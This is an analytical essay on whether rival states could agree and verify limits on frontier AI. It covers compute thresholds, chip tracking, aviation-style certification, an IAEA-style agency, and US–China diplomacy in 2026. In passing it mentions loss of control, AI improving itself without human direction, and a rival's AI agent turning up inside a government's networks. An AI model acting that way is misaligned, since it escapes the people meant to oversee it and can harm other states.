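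Countries have barely begun to limit military AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, a November 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans will keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has no inspections and probably constrains neither side much, since few generals want to let a machine make that decision.

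### Does anyone gain by cheating?

A government gains little by hiding an AI accident and almost nothing by helping terrorists. It could gain much more by secretly breaking limits on the most capable systems, because a stronger model than its rivals have could help its economy and its armed forces. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is not decisive if China can always catch up. But Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might produce far superhuman successors within months or a few years. A short lead could then decide the contest, and in the missile game, players cannot sustain restraint, however patient they are, when a breach has an even chance of deciding the contest.

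Winning might also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. Suppose that any race, whoever runs it, carries a chance p of a catastrophe that costs both states 20 points. With the other scores from the missile game, a state that races alone can expect

5(1 − p) − 20p = 5 − 25p

Joint restraint scores 3, so racing alone scores higher only if p is below 8 per cent. When p is 10 per cent, racing alone scores 2.5 and the game is a stag hunt. Each state then prefers joint restraint, but still races if it expects the other to, because racing together scores −1.1 and holding back alone scores −2. In a single round, each state needs to be about 64 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Fear of the technology therefore helps a great deal, but states still need verification.

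Both governments also have to share the fear. If one puts the risk at 10 per cent and the other at 2 per cent, the second still prefers to race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that disagreement about the risks is one of the obstacles critics raise. This disagreement may matter more than any technical obstacle, because a government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept a limit.

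### What inspectors could count

Developers train a leading AI model for months on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that this makes AI easier to monitor than most software. For many of the steps in making the chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, between six and 59 companies make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control.

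The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The last column of the table shows the estimated number of chips a developer would need to finish each run in 90 days, assuming chips like Nvidia's H100 that each do 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

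| Training run | Operations | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of monitoring under the draft treaty | 10²² | 3 |
| Start of the ban under the draft treaty | 10²⁴ | About 260 |
| Common threshold for extra government scrutiny in 2024 | 10²⁶ | About 26,000 |
| Largest run that may be possible by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | About 51 million |

Nobody could hide the run in the last row, which Belfield expects to draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. But 260 chips cost about 8 million dollars at 2025 prices and would fit in an ordinary building. A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one, as with limits on nuclear warheads.

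Scher and colleagues propose to deal with this by tracking almost all the chips. No one would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside a monitored site, and 16 would take about four years to reach the banned level. New chips are fairly easy to track from the factory. To find those that companies have already bought, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

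Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor does not learn the content of its work. This would ease the disclosure problem much as the X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory did. The method is still a proposal, and Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring.

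Inspectors would find some things very hard to check even with full access to the data centres. Finke points out that a cap on computing slows progress without stopping it, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount. Suppose these improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. After four years, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would match one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ today, about four times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of uranium in a bomb changes very little.

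The draft treaty would therefore also ban some research, and governments would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to discover breaches. The Soviet biological programme, which a defector exposed, is a discouraging precedent. Finished models also resemble microbes in that a thief or a government can copy the weights any number of times, so inspectors who know how many chips a country has still can't tell how many models it has.

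Some of the newest proposals would build the penalty into the hardware. Finke describes a scheme in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any party could halt the others' development by withholding its key. This would give an agreement limiting AI a way to exclude violators, which arms agreements usually lack. However, few governments would let a rival switch off their data centres, and Finke assumes an agreement would have to work without such keys.

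### How the three problems score

| | Safety standards and incident reports | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Limits on the most capable systems or military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incentive to cheat** | Moderate: late reports postpone embarrassment, and Information Age describes a delay of about three months | Low: Tsinghua CISS sees the clearest opportunity for early cooperation here | High: Scher and colleagues expect each side to fear the other's secret projects |
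| **Chance of a decisive lead** | Low, but Bucknall and colleagues note that some safety research also improves performance | Low: the protocol that Brookings describes would restrict neither government | Disputed: Finke puts the American lead at seven months, which automated research could widen |
| **Detection** | Good for released models, poor for internal ones such as the agent in EconoTimes' account | Poor: Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored | Good for huge training runs, as Belfield argues, but poor for research and small runs |
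| **Disclosure** | Moderate risk: Belfield thinks outside testers may need a model's weights | High risk: tests for biological or nuclear abilities can expose state secrets, according to Bucknall and colleagues | High risk: Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information |
| **Exclusion** | Possible: Belfield would make access to chips depend on accepting regulation | Weak: nobody can recall a downloaded model, and Yicai reports China's support for open ones | Strong while few companies make the chips, as Belfield finds |
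| **Speed of change** | Fast: according to The Straits Times, nobody can show that today's methods will work on stronger systems | Fast: Finke expects models to keep improving without more computing | Fast: the quickest data-centre project in Finke's figures took about four months |

AI safety standards come closest to meeting the conditions that helped aviation. Governments have the strongest incentives to cooperate against misuse, but violations are hardest to detect there because the people who commit them are not the parties that signed the agreement. Limits on the most capable systems have only one clear advantage, which is that few companies make advanced chips, and this may change.

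Vaynman and Volpe's theory implies that agreements on military AI are unlikely. The same chips can train a model that reads X-rays or one that chooses targets, so military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Both armed forces and industry also use AI widely. This combination puts AI in the dead zone, where the necessary inspections would expose too much.

A cap on all large training runs would make violations easier to detect, because inspectors would not have to work out whether a run was military. Any run above the limit would be a violation, just as any national enrichment plant would have been under the American plan of 1946. But inspectors would still have to enter data centres that companies and armed forces use for many other things, so the cap would do little to reduce the disclosure problem.

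### The aviation model

Robert Trager and colleagues set out the aviation model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries and their regulators, instead of individual companies or models. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also stop selling it specialised chips.

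Suppose a country lets its companies release powerful models without testing them. The organisation's auditors find that the regulator cannot delay a release, so they withdraw the country's certificate. Its software companies then lose their foreign customers and press their government to change the law. Thailand rebuilt its aviation regulator under similar pressure. The auditors would mostly examine laws, staff and procedures, so they would need to see far fewer secrets than an inspector who enters a data centre. The penalty also would not require a vote by a body in which the accused country has a veto.

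ICAO could write standards because airlines and governments already agreed on much of what the standards should contain, whereas AI testers are still working out what to measure. AI is also harder to check at the border. An aircraft has to land at a foreign airport, but a model's answers arrive over the internet, and customs officers have no easy way to tell which AI system a foreign company used to design a product or answer its customers.

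Large markets would be hard to exclude as well. A small country would suffer badly if the United States and the European Union refused its products, but neither could refuse China's at a tolerable cost. Trager's plan also covers only civilian AI, just as the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. The military exemption would matter more for AI because a government could move a project from a company to its defence ministry.

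Chinese critics would probably object especially to the chip penalty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference in China, describes export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. It calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. That would give more countries a voice, but the UN controls neither markets nor chips, so its members would have to impose the penalty.

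The aviation model seems best suited to standards and incident reports among countries that trade a lot with one another. It could begin with a group of willing governments, as the American and European checks on foreign airlines did. It offers much less protection against a great power that has decided to build something dangerous.

### The nuclear model

Belfield would add two institutions to national regulation. An International AI Agency would resemble the IAEA, with mandates to share research and benefits and to monitor safeguards. It would begin by testing models and agreeing on standards, then check compliance, and only later try inspecting data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would serve the same purpose as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a register, and only countries that met the agency's safeguards could import them.

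Losing the IAEA's technical help did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, but losing access to advanced chips would make it much harder for a country to train a leading AI model. Its chips would also fall further behind each year. Belfield admits that this argument depends on computing power continuing to drive progress. Better algorithms, or methods of spreading a training run over many small sites, would weaken it.

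Scher and colleagues go much further. They propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, each of which could also verify compliance by its own means. The coalition would pressure other countries with sanctions and export controls and, if that failed, disrupt their work on superintelligence. People could keep using existing models.

The draft addresses the politics of rivalry by giving China an equal place at the top, and it would require the United States to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits, leaked secrets, damage to industry and a risk that governments abuse their new powers. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

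Critics cited in Hatz's review argue that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for any of these lessons to transfer. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, they say, and it is mostly developed by private companies, digital and hard to detect. It also changes quickly and in ways that are hard to predict. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

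Hatz is right about research, but the critics' point is still a reason not to copy the institutions. The NPT controls a material that most of the economy never uses, whereas limits on chips would affect hospitals, banks and universities, which would lose something every year the limits lasted. Finke therefore argues that an agreement needs a planned way out, and recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation sets the conditions for raising the limit. None of the existing treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

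The order of events also seems to matter. According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. China could see Belfield's chip agreement in the same way, since it builds on American export controls and Belfield pairs it with an American-led project to train the most advanced models. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this objection only by requiring more of the United States than any American government has been willing to consider.

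Some strategists expect deterrence to take the place of a treaty. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power refrains from seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. This needs no inspectors, but the rivals would still have to know which data centres to attack and when. They would also have to act on uncertain evidence about a project's purpose, and arms control inspections are most useful when such evidence is uncertain.

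### Technical cooperation between rivals

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research rivals could share. They compare four areas and look for harm of four kinds:

- The research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help a rival to catch up.
- It might expose secrets.
- It might give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

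Bucknall and colleagues find that research on verification mechanisms and on shared protocols suits cooperation best. Verification is especially attractive because neither side will rely on a monitoring device that only the other has built and tested. A good device would also allow both sides to accept a wider range of agreements later. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping arms control talks progress.

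Chinese and American researchers already know one another's work. Bucknall and colleagues found that Chinese scientists have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety since 2017, although most such papers have no foreign authors. Former officials and scholars also meet unofficially. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025) reports that more than 30 of them met in November 2025 and discussed how to rank AI risks and what they meant by "loss of control".

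Opponents argue that any cooperation on AI with a rival endangers national security. Their concern has some basis, because methods that make a model safer often make it more capable too. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. Similar suspicion of cooperation ended the exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in 1999.

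Another weakness is that Bucknall and colleagues leave assessing the benefits of cooperation in each area to later work. Some research may be safe to share because it matters little. Verification research clearly matters, but it prepares for agreements that governments may never want. This is the easiest of the three models to start, but it changes the least by itself.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

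Britain has announced the most ambitious official plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes the G20, a group of large economies, will agree during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) gives it four elements:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
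- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for instance, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These cover safety standards, incident reports and misuse. Burnham also warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, but the four elements set no limit on how capable a system may be. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month.

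Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. But in the aviation model, national regulators enforce the standards, so Britain would have more to offer if it already had such a law. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) says that Britain also needs the United States and China to take part.

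In the G20's last joint statement on the subject, however, innovation ministers asked each country to make its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, though they left room for international discussions. They also urged countries to avoid rules that would hinder innovation, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*. The United States hosted the meeting in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling it "a historic moment of unity". A voluntary compact would be compatible with the ministers' statement, but certification backed by trade penalties would be hard to reconcile with it.

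China is building its own institutions. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes how President Xi Jinping promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July and promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. At the September meeting, China's delegate said that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI standards.

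Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and other governments have linked their AI testing institutes in an international network since 2024. Zeng and colleagues describe the network's joint tests of advanced models, which are the closest equivalent so far to the technical panels that draft ICAO's standards. The network has no power over companies, and China was not a founding member.

Talks between the United States and China have progressed further than seemed likely two years ago. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that at the countries' first meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the United States had sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China had sent diplomats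 who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Later that month the two presidents agreed to open a channel for incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with another round planned for November.

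EconoTimes found in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. The two governments also used different names for the talks, which the White House calls a dialogue on "super intelligence". These gaps matter because a government that sees a rival's AI agent inside its networks could mistake an accident for an attack. The channel would not have helped Australia either, because Australia is not a party to it.

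The disclosure problem has appeared in these talks even without inspectors. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue the dialogue gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win support at home, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl only partly support this, because they required so little. The Australian breach was apparently too small to have a similar effect.

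Rivalry over chips has continued alongside the talks. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is meant to stop those companies from using the internet to access chips they are not allowed to import.

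The rule makes both the aviation and the nuclear model harder to apply to China. The threat to withhold chips can deter a breach only if a country that complies keeps its access to them, but Washington restricts China's access regardless of its safety record. Washington could offer to ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, but the Carnegie Endowment argues that it should reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024.
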